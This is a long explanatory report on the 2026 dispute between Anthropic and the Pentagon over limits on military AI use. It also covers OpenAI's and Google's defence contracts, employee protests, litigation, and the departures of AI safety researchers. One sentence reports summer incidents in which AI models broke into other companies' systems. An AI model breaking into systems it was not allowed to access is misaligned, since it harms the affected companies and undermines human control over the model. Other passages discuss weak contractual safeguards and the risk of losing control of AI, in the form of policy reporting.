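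No public evidence directly shows that fear of losing staff led Anthropic to refuse. Axios cited one unnamed source who described disquiet among the company's engineers about working with the Pentagon but did not say that anyone had threatened to leave. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) comes closer to showing this, reporting that some investors said in early March that Amodei could not now give in "without alienating a core group of employees and consumers". Their view helps explain why Anthropic could not easily reverse its decision, but not why it made the decision, and they were guessing at how staff would react.

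Amodei's memo suggests that staff pressure was not behind Anthropic's refusal. Palantir had offered Anthropic software that would supposedly block forbidden uses, and Amodei complained that Palantir had assumed Anthropic's problem was "you have some unhappy employees". A chief executive would rather appear principled than pressured by staff, but the same limits were already in place in 2025, and Amodei had wanted conditions on government access to AI as early as 2018, so the founders' convictions are enough to explain the refusal.

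Staff also had a financial reason to want the dispute to end, because Anthropic was arranging for employees to sell shares at the time. No report suggests that they pressed Amodei to settle.

Anthropic's investors disagreed about the dispute. Mathews (2026) spoke to six of them for *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. One flatly opposed the company's position, another regretted that a national security dispute had become public, and a third called it a "net positive" that had won millions of supporters. The chief executive of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest backers, reportedly declined to take its side when he met Hegseth. Other large investors contacted the administration to try to calm the dispute, but none of the investors could order Amodei to sign.

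### "We Will Not Be Divided"

As the deadline approached, Google and OpenAI employees published an open letter asking their leaders to refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in (Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026)).

A calculation with invented figures shows why this fear matters. Suppose signing would do a lab 30 units of harm through staff and public anger, refusing alongside its rival would do 10, and refusing alone would do 100. The lab does better by refusing only if it thinks the rival is at least 78 per cent likely to refuse too. A joint letter can make each company more confident that the other will refuse, and it can also increase the harm from signing. If that harm rose to 50, a 56 per cent chance would be enough. But if it were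 below 10, the lab would sign even if it were certain that its rival would refuse.

The letter gained signatures quickly. The Decoder gave an early count for each company, Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* gave a later one, and Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) gave the count on 28 February. The shares below are based on about 190,000 employees at Google's parent company and 4,000 at OpenAI.

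| Count | Google | Share of staff | OpenAI | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 27 February | 175 | 0.1% | Nearly 50 | 1.2% |
| Shortly afterwards | Almost 400 | 0.2% | Over 50 | Over 1% |
| 28 February | 573 | 0.3% | 93 | 2.3% |

The open letter had nearly 900 signatures by 10 March (Fortune, 2026) and later almost 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Google's share looks small partly because most of its employees do not build AI models. OpenAI's share is more informative. In November 2023, 97 per cent of its staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return, about forty times the share who signed this one.

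The letter also came too late to keep the labs united. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI was close to doing so. Altman had said that week that OpenAI, like Anthropic, would not allow its models in autonomous weapons, and he told staff in a memo that the dispute was "an issue for the whole industry". He was already negotiating his own deal, according to Hvylya, which summarised reporting by The Atlantic. Employees could share their own views with staff at other companies, but they couldn't say what their executives would do.

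### What OpenAI signed and then changed

On 28 February, OpenAI published extracts from its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The main clause lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". The limits that follow mostly repeat existing rules. The models may not direct autonomous weapons on their own if "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Current policy does not forbid autonomous weapons, so this clause prohibits little that the Pentagon could otherwise do. On surveillance, the original wording excluded only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as existing law already defined it.

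OpenAI argued that the contract locks in today's rules even if the government later relaxes them. The published extracts only partly support this. They cite a dated version of the Pentagon's weapons directive, but the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. Amodei warned his staff that Hegseth could change that policy on his own.

OpenAI relied more heavily on technical safeguards. It would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety filters, and involve security-cleared employees. It claimed that running the models only in the cloud ruled out fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model on the weapon itself. However, a drone with a working data link could receive targets from a model in a data centre. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, called such safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater", because a model cannot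 detect whether a human is checking its output or whose data it is processing. OpenAI does not address this criticism in its published account.

On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the contract to state that the models shall not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, and that this ban covers deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired" personal data. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, explained that the original contract mentioned only "private information", which left the Pentagon free to use data bought from brokers.

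The amendment made it a breach of contract for the Pentagon to deliberately use OpenAI's models to track Americans with bought location records. This limit goes beyond the law, and the Pentagon had said it would not accept such limits.

The limit is weak. The Financial Times reported that lawyers and employees saw a loophole in words such as "deliberate", since the government could claim it had collected information on Americans incidentally. The clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so government lawyers could argue that any lawful analysis is allowed. OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but it would first have to detect the violation. The amendment added nothing on weapons.

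OpenAI's assurance about intelligence agencies may be even weaker. Altman said the Pentagon had affirmed that agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use the models without "a follow-on modification" to the contract (Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026)). The published amendment does not include this promise. The Intercept (2026) could not establish whether the promise was binding, and Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, told a critic she was not obliged to share the contract language.

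If Amodei's account is accurate, the Pentagon refused Anthropic a phrase about bulk data and accepted a similar one from OpenAI within days. The qualifying words in OpenAI's version may have made it easier to accept. The Pentagon also needed OpenAI more by then, because it had just expelled its only supplier of this kind on classified networks. Or it may have objected more to Anthropic than to the limits. Amodei told staff in a memo that the administration resented his company for supporting AI regulation and for not donating to Trump, whereas OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had reportedly given $25 million to a pro-Trump group. Amodei later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

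### Did OpenAI's staff cause the amendment?

OpenAI amended the deal three days after signing it. By then, employees, customers and lawyers had all objected. Nearly 100 of its staff had signed the open letter. Users were deleting ChatGPT, and by Monday Claude had replaced it as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's store. Over the weekend, Altman defended the agreement in a public question session on X, where he admitted that "the optics don't look good" (Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). He held his staff meeting on Tuesday, the day after the amendment.

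That order suggests that the public backlash mattered more, though executives may have heard a lot from staff in private over the weekend. The amendment's content also supports this, since it addressed the gap over purchased data that outside critics had found but didn't change the autonomous weapons clause, which the staff letter had objected to just as strongly. Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation cannot have been a cause, because she announced it five days later.

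Amodei wrote that OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms in the original deal because "they cared about placating employees, and we actually cared about preventing abuses" (NDTV's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Slams Sam Altman For 'Straight-Up Lies' In Pentagon Deal*). He had no inside knowledge of OpenAI's reasoning and was angry when he wrote this. His explanation is still plausible, and it implies that employees can push a company to announce red lines without being able to check whether the contract protects those limits.

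At Tuesday's meeting, Altman told staff that the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI on what its models could safely do but did not want its opinion on particular military operations. Staff might approve of the attack on Iran and object to the one on Venezuela, he said, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* attributes the quotation to a source who spoke to ABC News. At least two senior employees left over the deal, one of them for Anthropic, according to another Hvylya summary.

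Documents released in September raised further doubts. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that one version of the contract described "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to a version with the same number. OpenAI said the version in the article was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. The government's lawyer first confirmed that this version was the signed contract, withdrew that confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final version.

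The outlet had asked only for final documents, and this one was not marked as a draft. But the Pentagon has since said that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase, and neither side has released a text that would settle the matter. The documents still show that the Pentagon wanted a more compliant model, and that OpenAI's staff could not have learned this from what the company published.

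The contract OpenAI signed on 27 February also provides for its engineers to work alongside the military, including at combatant commands, which run operations in the field. It has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of the section's text. The Intercept found no such section in Google's or xAI's papers, but it was still waiting for their classified agreements, which may contain one.

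### Google's staff and the April deal

Google's staff had something that protesters in earlier campaigns had lacked, which was time. They began objecting two months before the company signed.

Alex Turner, the research scientist who tried to enlist Jeff Dean, began the campaign with a post in an internal discussion channel on 26 February. More than 125 colleagues reacted to the post with a heart, and Turner contacted them privately. Within a day or two, about 250 people had signed a petition asking Dean to fight for limits on military use. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, the petition was meant to show Dean that he would have support. Turner regrets that the campaign requested protections only for Americans, because this conceded too much before bargaining began.

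Outsiders gave little help. At a conference in Paris that week, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, agreed to seek a statement from the association that organised the event. It promised its members a poll but then dropped the idea.

Staff had more success in court. When Anthropic sued on 9 March, employees of Google and OpenAI filed a supporting brief as outside experts, in a personal capacity, arguing that the company's technical and policy concerns were legitimate. Dean signed, as did 18 people from Google DeepMind, eight of them at Turner's request. Later that month Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the designation, noting that outside briefs had described wide harm to the public interest, including discouraging discussion of AI safety. Several groups and companies, including Microsoft, had filed briefs, so the employees can claim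 only part of the credit.

Some Pentagon officials had been wary of Google since Project Maven, and the brief also added to their wariness, according to the *New York Times* report that Turner quotes. A wary customer may offer less work, or it may insist on terms that give the supplier's staff no way to interfere.

Turner's 25-page proposal was more modest than most protesters' demands. Google's chief scientist would appoint a seven-member body to review sensitive contracts, with two seats for the cloud business. The body could delay a deal by no more than ten days. Executives could overrule it, but a yearly report to AI staff would record that they had. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Demis Hassabis, who asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it. Their subordinates told Turner to expect an answer in months.

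Throughout March, senior managers had assured Turner that Google would never sign an "all lawful use" deal. Such assurances can weaken a campaign even when managers believe them, because people who expect their leaders to refuse see little need to organise.

On 27 April more than 600 employees called on Sundar Pichai to reject classified AI work. Google signed within hours, IBTimes UK reported. Turner learned of it late that night from a group chat, because Google made no internal announcement. The agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", according to *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026). It also says that the models "should not" be used for certain purposes, which Turner reads as a hope with no legal force. On that reading, Google obtained weaker limits on use than OpenAI did.

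The letter's timing and demand both hurt its chances. Negotiators had probably finished by the time it appeared, and the signatories wanted Google to give up all classified AI work. Turner signed but thought this was the wrong limit to set. However, Google's managers had received the narrower proposal almost four weeks earlier, and it also failed.

Turner had predicted the outcome in a memo to colleagues. Google held many government contracts, faced antitrust cases brought by the same government, and had already loosened its AI principles. By April it knew that OpenAI and xAI would take any work it turned down, and that the Pentagon would punish a refusal. No reporting shows Google's investors intervening on either side. With so many reasons to sign, Google would have refused only under a very large threat from its staff, and Turner does not think anyone made one.

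The table sets the three companies side by side. The last row is a judgement from the available evidence.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refused, 26 February | Signed 27 February, amended 2 March | Signed 27 April |
| Limits sought or won beyond existing law | Sought bans on both disputed uses | Won a ban on deliberate tracking with bought data | None known to be binding |
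| Visible staff pressure | Reported disquiet | Nearly 100 signatures, a few departures | About 250 signatures to Dean, over 600 to Pichai |
| Likeliest main reason | Founders' convictions | Wish to win the work; public anger explains the amendment | Government business and fear of retaliation |

Visible protest was greatest at the company that conceded least to protesters. Employees organise when they expect their leaders to do something they oppose, and Anthropic's staff had little reason to petition a chief executive who was already refusing the Pentagon's demand. The pattern therefore does not show that protest is useless or counterproductive.

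### What refusal cost and gained Anthropic

The $200 million contract was a small loss for Anthropic. Spread over two years, it came to about 0.5 per cent of the $19 billion a year that the company was earning by early March. The government's retaliation threatened a much larger loss. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and the State and Treasury departments began to drop it. Hegseth announced that every military contractor would have to stop using Anthropic's products anywhere in its business. The $60 billion in the headline of Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) is the total that investors had put into the company.

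The formal order was much narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation letter of 4 March covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so contractors could keep using it for everything else. Some customers may have left anyway to avoid trouble with the administration, but nobody has measured how many.

The refusal also brought Anthropic new users. The company said that more people signed up on Monday 2 March than on any previous day. Its annualised revenue had risen from $14 billion to $19 billion in a few weeks, but about 80 per cent of its revenue came from business customers, and demand for its coding tools was growing before the dispute. The new sign-ups therefore explain little of the increase. But they show that a lab can refuse the Pentagon without losing public support, which executives at other labs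 could not have known in January.

Anthropic's refusal did not take Claude out of combat, which disappointed employees who had hoped it would. US Central Command used Claude in the war with Iran, including to identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. Anthropic's red lines had never excluded strikes that a person approves, and the company had offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost while the Pentagon found a replacement. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

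The courts have split over the designation because the Pentagon used two separate laws. In March, Lin called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", and in August she ruled that the designation before her was unlawful. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found sufficient grounds for treating Claude as a national security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

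On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The company warned that letting the decision stand would expose American firms to punishment for turning down the Pentagon (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). By the next day, Bot Mutiny had seen no government response or ruling on the petition.

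### Who should decide on lawful military use?

Defence officials objected to a supplier having a veto as much as to Anthropic's particular limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, wrote in a post reproduced by Finviz that the Pentagon would obey the law but "not bend to whims of any one for-profit tech company". Another official told Axios that the limits had large grey areas, and that the military could not negotiate each use with a supplier or risk Claude blocking one unexpectedly. *In Claude We Trust?* (Thayer, 2026) argues on democratic grounds that the federal government, including Congress, should decide the terms of war, and that no company should, least of all a rich one with an ideological agenda.

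The argument applies with more force to staff, because voters can remove a president and shareholders can sometimes remove a chief executive, but nobody elects the researchers whose departure a lab fears most. Their influence might also extend beyond weapons. On the day of Anthropic's deadline, worker groups at Amazon, Google and Microsoft published a letter linking Anthropic's stand to their own campaigns over services for Trump's deportation programme (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*). Turner's campaign had also begun with immigration enforcement. An official could reasonably ask which lawful policies would survive if every contractor's staff had to approve them.

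Amodei accepted much of this, agreeing that the military makes operational decisions and that the Pentagon may choose suppliers who share its vision. He saw Anthropic as setting conditions on a sale, as any business may, and leaving the government free to buy elsewhere. The government bought elsewhere the same day. Amodei's argument is a good answer for a single company, and it also shows why punishing the refusal was harder to justify than ending the contract.

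It works less well for the staff who signed "We Will Not Be Divided". They wanted all the leading labs to refuse together, and if they had succeeded, the government would have had a legal power that it could not use. Their defenders can reply that Congress could still have compelled the companies to supply the models, or paid for public ones, so a united refusal would have forced elected politicians to debate the question openly. That reply depends on Congress being willing to act, and Turner compares Congress to "a potted plant in the corner".

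A military use of AI can also be lawful without being democratically approved. Congress has never voted on whether the military may use AI to analyse purchased records of Americans' lives. The rules on autonomous weapons come largely from a Pentagon directive, which the defence secretary can rewrite. An "any lawful use" clause therefore lets the Pentagon set some of its own limits. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement (Security Management). Anthropic's supporters ask why the department would not put that in the contract. Officials answer that, whatever their plans, a supplier has no right to demand it.

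Voters cannot judge contracts they are not allowed to read, which further weakens the democratic case. But the companies kept the terms secret too, and even OpenAI's staff had to rely on extracts. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticises both sides. She told The Intercept that private corporations were making decisions about warfare "that are ultimately state obligations", including which guardrails should constrain a state's military.

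The objection is weakest against an employee who declines to do the work, because the company can still find someone else to build the weapon and the government can still use it. The objection becomes stronger as more employees act together and fewer suppliers remain, which are also the conditions that give employees the most leverage.

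## What happens to safety researchers after a dispute

Alex Turner resigned after failing to stop Google's Pentagon contract and had no job to go to. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reported that by October 2026 Turner was on the witness list for a New York City Council hearing on AI risks, alongside former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. Other researchers who lost arguments with their leaders have also left their companies and joined the public debate. Most of them left over safety in general rather than a contract. But safety researchers are among the staff most likely to object to a dangerous use of a lab's models, so their departure can affect what the lab agrees to next.

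### The group that founded Anthropic

Seven people who left OpenAI around the end of 2020 founded Anthropic early the next year. In an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Dario Amodei said that he and his future co-founders had been among the first to recognise how reliably models improve with more data and computing power. They expected very powerful systems to follow, and wanted to build them with more care than they thought OpenAI would take. Amodei later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was "incredibly unproductive" to argue with someone else's vision. He advised people who disagreed to leave with colleagues they trusted and pursue their own vision.

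Few researchers can follow that advice. Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and several of the others had helped build GPT-3, its most advanced model at the time. They left as a team and raised $124 million within months. OpenAI soon replaced part of what it had lost by hiring Jan Leike from DeepMind in January 2021 to lead its work on alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend.

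### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they wrote a paper with outside academics about the harms of large language models, including bias and energy use. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked who had made the decision and why, and said that without an answer she would arrange a date to leave. On 2 December Google told her it was accepting her resignation immediately. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

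Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, defended the decision and told staff that the paper ignored relevant work. A little over five years later, Turner sought Dean's help against the Pentagon contract.

About 2,700 Google employees signed a letter protesting Gebru's treatment. Mitchell searched her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of its systems. Samy Bengio, who had managed both women, resigned in April and went to Apple.

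Gebru founded a nonprofit, the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Mitchell joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. Publicity from the dispute helped make their paper one of the most cited criticisms of language models.

Sundar Pichai apologised for the distrust that Gebru's departure from Google had caused. Reuters reported in February 2021 that the company would change how it reviewed research before publication, and in May a Google vice-president announced a plan to double the responsible AI staff to 200. The protesters who stayed had therefore won better procedures and perhaps more colleagues, but neither of the team's leaders returned.

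### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received close to that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

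The team lost people over several months. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it accused of leaking information. He said the document in question contained nothing sensitive and that managers had been angry with him for warning the board about weak security. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked outside the team, resigned the same month, putting his equity at risk.

Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations on 14 May, six months after the crisis over Sam Altman's dismissal. Sutskever expressed confidence in OpenAI in his farewell message. Leike wrote three days later that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that week and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

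John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over the alignment work, then left for Anthropic in August. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment research and denied that OpenAI had failed to support it. He has since left Anthropic, and *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by AI company employees, lists him as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI developer.

Kokotajlo gave the best available count of departures relative to team size. He told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that about 16 remained, a loss of about 47 per cent within a year. OpenAI lost about a third of its recruits over two years, judging by SignalFire's figures. Kokotajlo was a critic who had already left the company, and his total depends on whose work counts as safety, but ordinary turnover is unlikely to explain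 so large a gap.

### Later teams at OpenAI

OpenAI disbanded a second group, AGI Readiness, in October 2024. Its head, Miles Brundage, had advised the company on how well prepared it and the rest of the world were for AI that could do most human work. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready. His reasons for leaving were less hostile than Leike's. He wanted to publish more freely and to judge the industry from outside it. Rosie Campbell, a member of his team, left soon afterwards. She told colleagues that changes at the company had unsettled her, as had the loss of so many people who had shaped its culture.

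OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted from September 2024 until early 2026. It had six or seven members, who explained the company's mission to staff and the public. When the newsletter Platformer reported in February 2026 that the team no longer existed, OpenAI described the change as routine reorganisation. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, stayed at the company as "chief futurist", and his colleagues moved to other teams.

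OpenAI continued to hire for safety posts. In December 2025 it advertised for a head of preparedness, who would assess its models for severe risks, at a salary of $555,000 plus shares. It hired a researcher from Anthropic for the post in February. The end of a named team is therefore poor evidence of how much safety work a company does. Losing a separate team may still matter to anyone who wants to object, because such a team has a leader who can take a complaint to executives and a budget that outsiders can ask about.

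### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, a prominent safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026. He had led its safeguards research, including work on bioterrorism, according to Digital Watch's *AI safety leader quits Anthropic with global risk warning*. In a public letter, he warned that "the world is in peril" and described how hard it was to let values govern actions. He planned to study poetry. About a million people saw the post.

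Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining rather than safety, drew a far larger audience seven months later. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in the year because he thought Anthropic was more cautious, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). On 8 September he announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned and was leaving the industry.

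A researcher who resigned from Anthropic, and who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, and a self-improving system would design its own successors. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives admitted their fear in private but toned it down for the press. According to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, he thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but raced anyway because they expected any competitor to behave worse.

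Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed that he did not call it fake. He also did not think private companies should make such decisions alone, and he suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Several of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct" and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He said that the risk from current models was low, and that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that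 "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

These replies are better evidence than the resignation about what people inside the company believe, but they do not establish that the belief is correct. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, though not an eccentric one. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that losing control of advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly severe.

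Critics objected that Coxon offered no specific evidence of wrongdoing. Fortune (2026) reported that the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and expected bad policy to follow. The criticism is partly fair. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. This was a prediction, so he could not document it as an employee could document a skipped test.

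Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. Giving up those shares makes it harder to argue that he was promoting the company's stock, a common suspicion when AI staff warn that their products are dangerous. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI at least as severely.

Neither company commented immediately. Anthropic later told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, a software developer's blog post (paddo, 2026). On 13 September, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

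#### What company heads and politicians did next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published the day before, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

Anthropic had been moving towards this change for months, so Coxon does not deserve all the credit for it. Semafor reported an earlier call in which the company said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced work. In July Amodei signed a staff statement asking the US government to help develop ways of doing so. The essay's two main concerns were faster self-improvement and the summer's incidents in which AI models had broken into other companies' systems. Coxon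 may have affected the essay's timing or made it more forceful, since Amodei went from wanting the option of a slowdown to saying one was necessary.

Amodei also rejected the remedy Coxon had raised, writing in the essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Karpf asked why the head of the company winning the race should decide how fast it is run. Coxon's complaint was similar, and Amodei did not answer it by agreeing with him about the danger. Cheng (2026) noted in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing the industry to speed up.

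Politicians reacted within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had opposed state regulation of AI, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. He was already working on the bill. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that Cruz had joined Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune in backing a bill that would let federal regulators block models posing a catastrophic risk.

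By early October none of this had become law. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) described Congress as inactive and said that President Trump had signed an agreement that largely left the companies to police themselves. Coxon told the New York councillors that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path. The council was considering a rule that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines paid by AI companies that broke the law. The rule would not have paid Coxon, because he had not accused Anthropic of breaking the law.

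In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why Coxon reached more than 100 million views when Leike's similar post had reached 6.1 million. Public opinion had turned against data centres in the meantime, so more people were ready to believe the worst of AI companies. Lichtenberg also described research on how repetition can make a claim seem more plausible. Repetition has this effect equally on true and false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience is little evidence of whether he was right. His success is also hard to repeat, because the next person to resign cannot control the public mood or count on senior colleagues to agree.

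Two researchers left Google DeepMind within a week. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that Bilal Chughtai feared AI was advancing faster than alignment research, while Josh Engels thought advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years.

### Where they went

The table lists 17 people who left AI labs after a dispute or with a public warning. The list is a selection of well-known cases rather than a sample. The reasons for leaving come from the people's own statements where they made any, and the last column gives each person's latest publicly known position or activity.

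| Person and employer | Left | Stated reason | How | Later post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, OpenAI | Dec 2020 | A different vision of how to build AI safely | Resigned | Chief executive, Anthropic |
| Daniela Amodei, OpenAI | Late 2020 | Shared that vision | Resigned | President, Anthropic |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Dec 2020 | Google's demand that she withdraw a paper | Disputed | Founder, Distributed AI Research Institute |
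| Margaret Mitchell, Google | Feb 2021 | Google cited moved files; she had been documenting Gebru's treatment | Dismissed | Hugging Face |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Apr 2024 | OpenAI cited a leak; he cited his warning about security | Dismissed | Founder of an investment fund |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Apr 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | Resigned | AI Futures Project |
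| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | May 2024 | A project that mattered to him personally | Resigned | Chief executive, Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had lost out to products | Resigned | Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | Oct 2024 | Independence and freedom to publish | Resigned | Founder of an institute for auditing AI |
| Rosie Campbell, OpenAI | Late 2024 | Changes in the company and loss of colleagues | Resigned | Eleos AI, which studies AI welfare |
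| Richard Ngo, OpenAI | Nov 2024 | Harder to trust that his work would do good | Resigned | Independent researcher |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI | Nov 2024 | Later said the pace of AI terrified him | Resigned | Writer on AI policy |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Feb 2026 | Global dangers and conflicts of values | Resigned | Planned to study poetry |
| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind | Mid-2026 | The Pentagon contract | Resigned | Unclear |
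| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Sept 2026 | An irresponsible race to superintelligence | Resigned | Campaigning for regulation |
| Bilal Chughtai, Google DeepMind | Sept 2026 | AI outpacing alignment research | Resigned | Unclear |
| Josh Engels, Google DeepMind | Sept 2026 | Serious harm possible within five years | Resigned | Unclear |

Four of the 17 started or co-founded companies, and two joined other AI companies. Four went to nonprofit research groups, and three took up independent research or policy work. One planned to leave the field, and the position of the other three is unclear.

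Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ilya Sutskever both did well after leaving OpenAI. Aschenbrenner's fund was managing more than $1.5 billion by 2025, and Sutskever's company reached a valuation of $32 billion that year without selling a product. Both are exceptional, and a junior researcher who lost a similar argument might find it much harder to get another job.

The list probably undercounts leavers who join rivals, because people who change employers quietly do not appear on it. SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse. Most of them may have moved for money or interesting work, but for several years a worried OpenAI researcher could take the same skills to a company that promised to be more careful and give up little. Coxon had already made that move and was not satisfied with the result.

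### What departures do to the company left behind

One view is that each departure makes the next risky decision easier, because the people most willing to object leave first. In an invented example, ten safety staff review a dangerous contract. Two each have a 60 per cent chance of objecting, and the other eight each have a 10 per cent chance. If they decide independently, there is a 93 per cent chance that somebody objects. If the two outspoken members leave and nobody replaces them, the chance falls to 57 per cent. A company can lose much of its internal criticism this way while keeping most of its safety staff.

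OpenAI's record after 2024 gives this view some support. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company was giving testers days to check new models, down from months. That month, OpenAI also revised its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. People like Leike would probably have fought both changes.

The order of events, however, weakens the case that departures led companies to loosen their safety commitments. OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of computing power before its leaders left, and this neglect helped cause the departures. Anthropic also dropped its promise on safeguards in February 2026, although it had seen no exodus like OpenAI's. Both companies gave competition as the reason, so competition may explain most of the loosening, and the exits may have made it somewhat easier.

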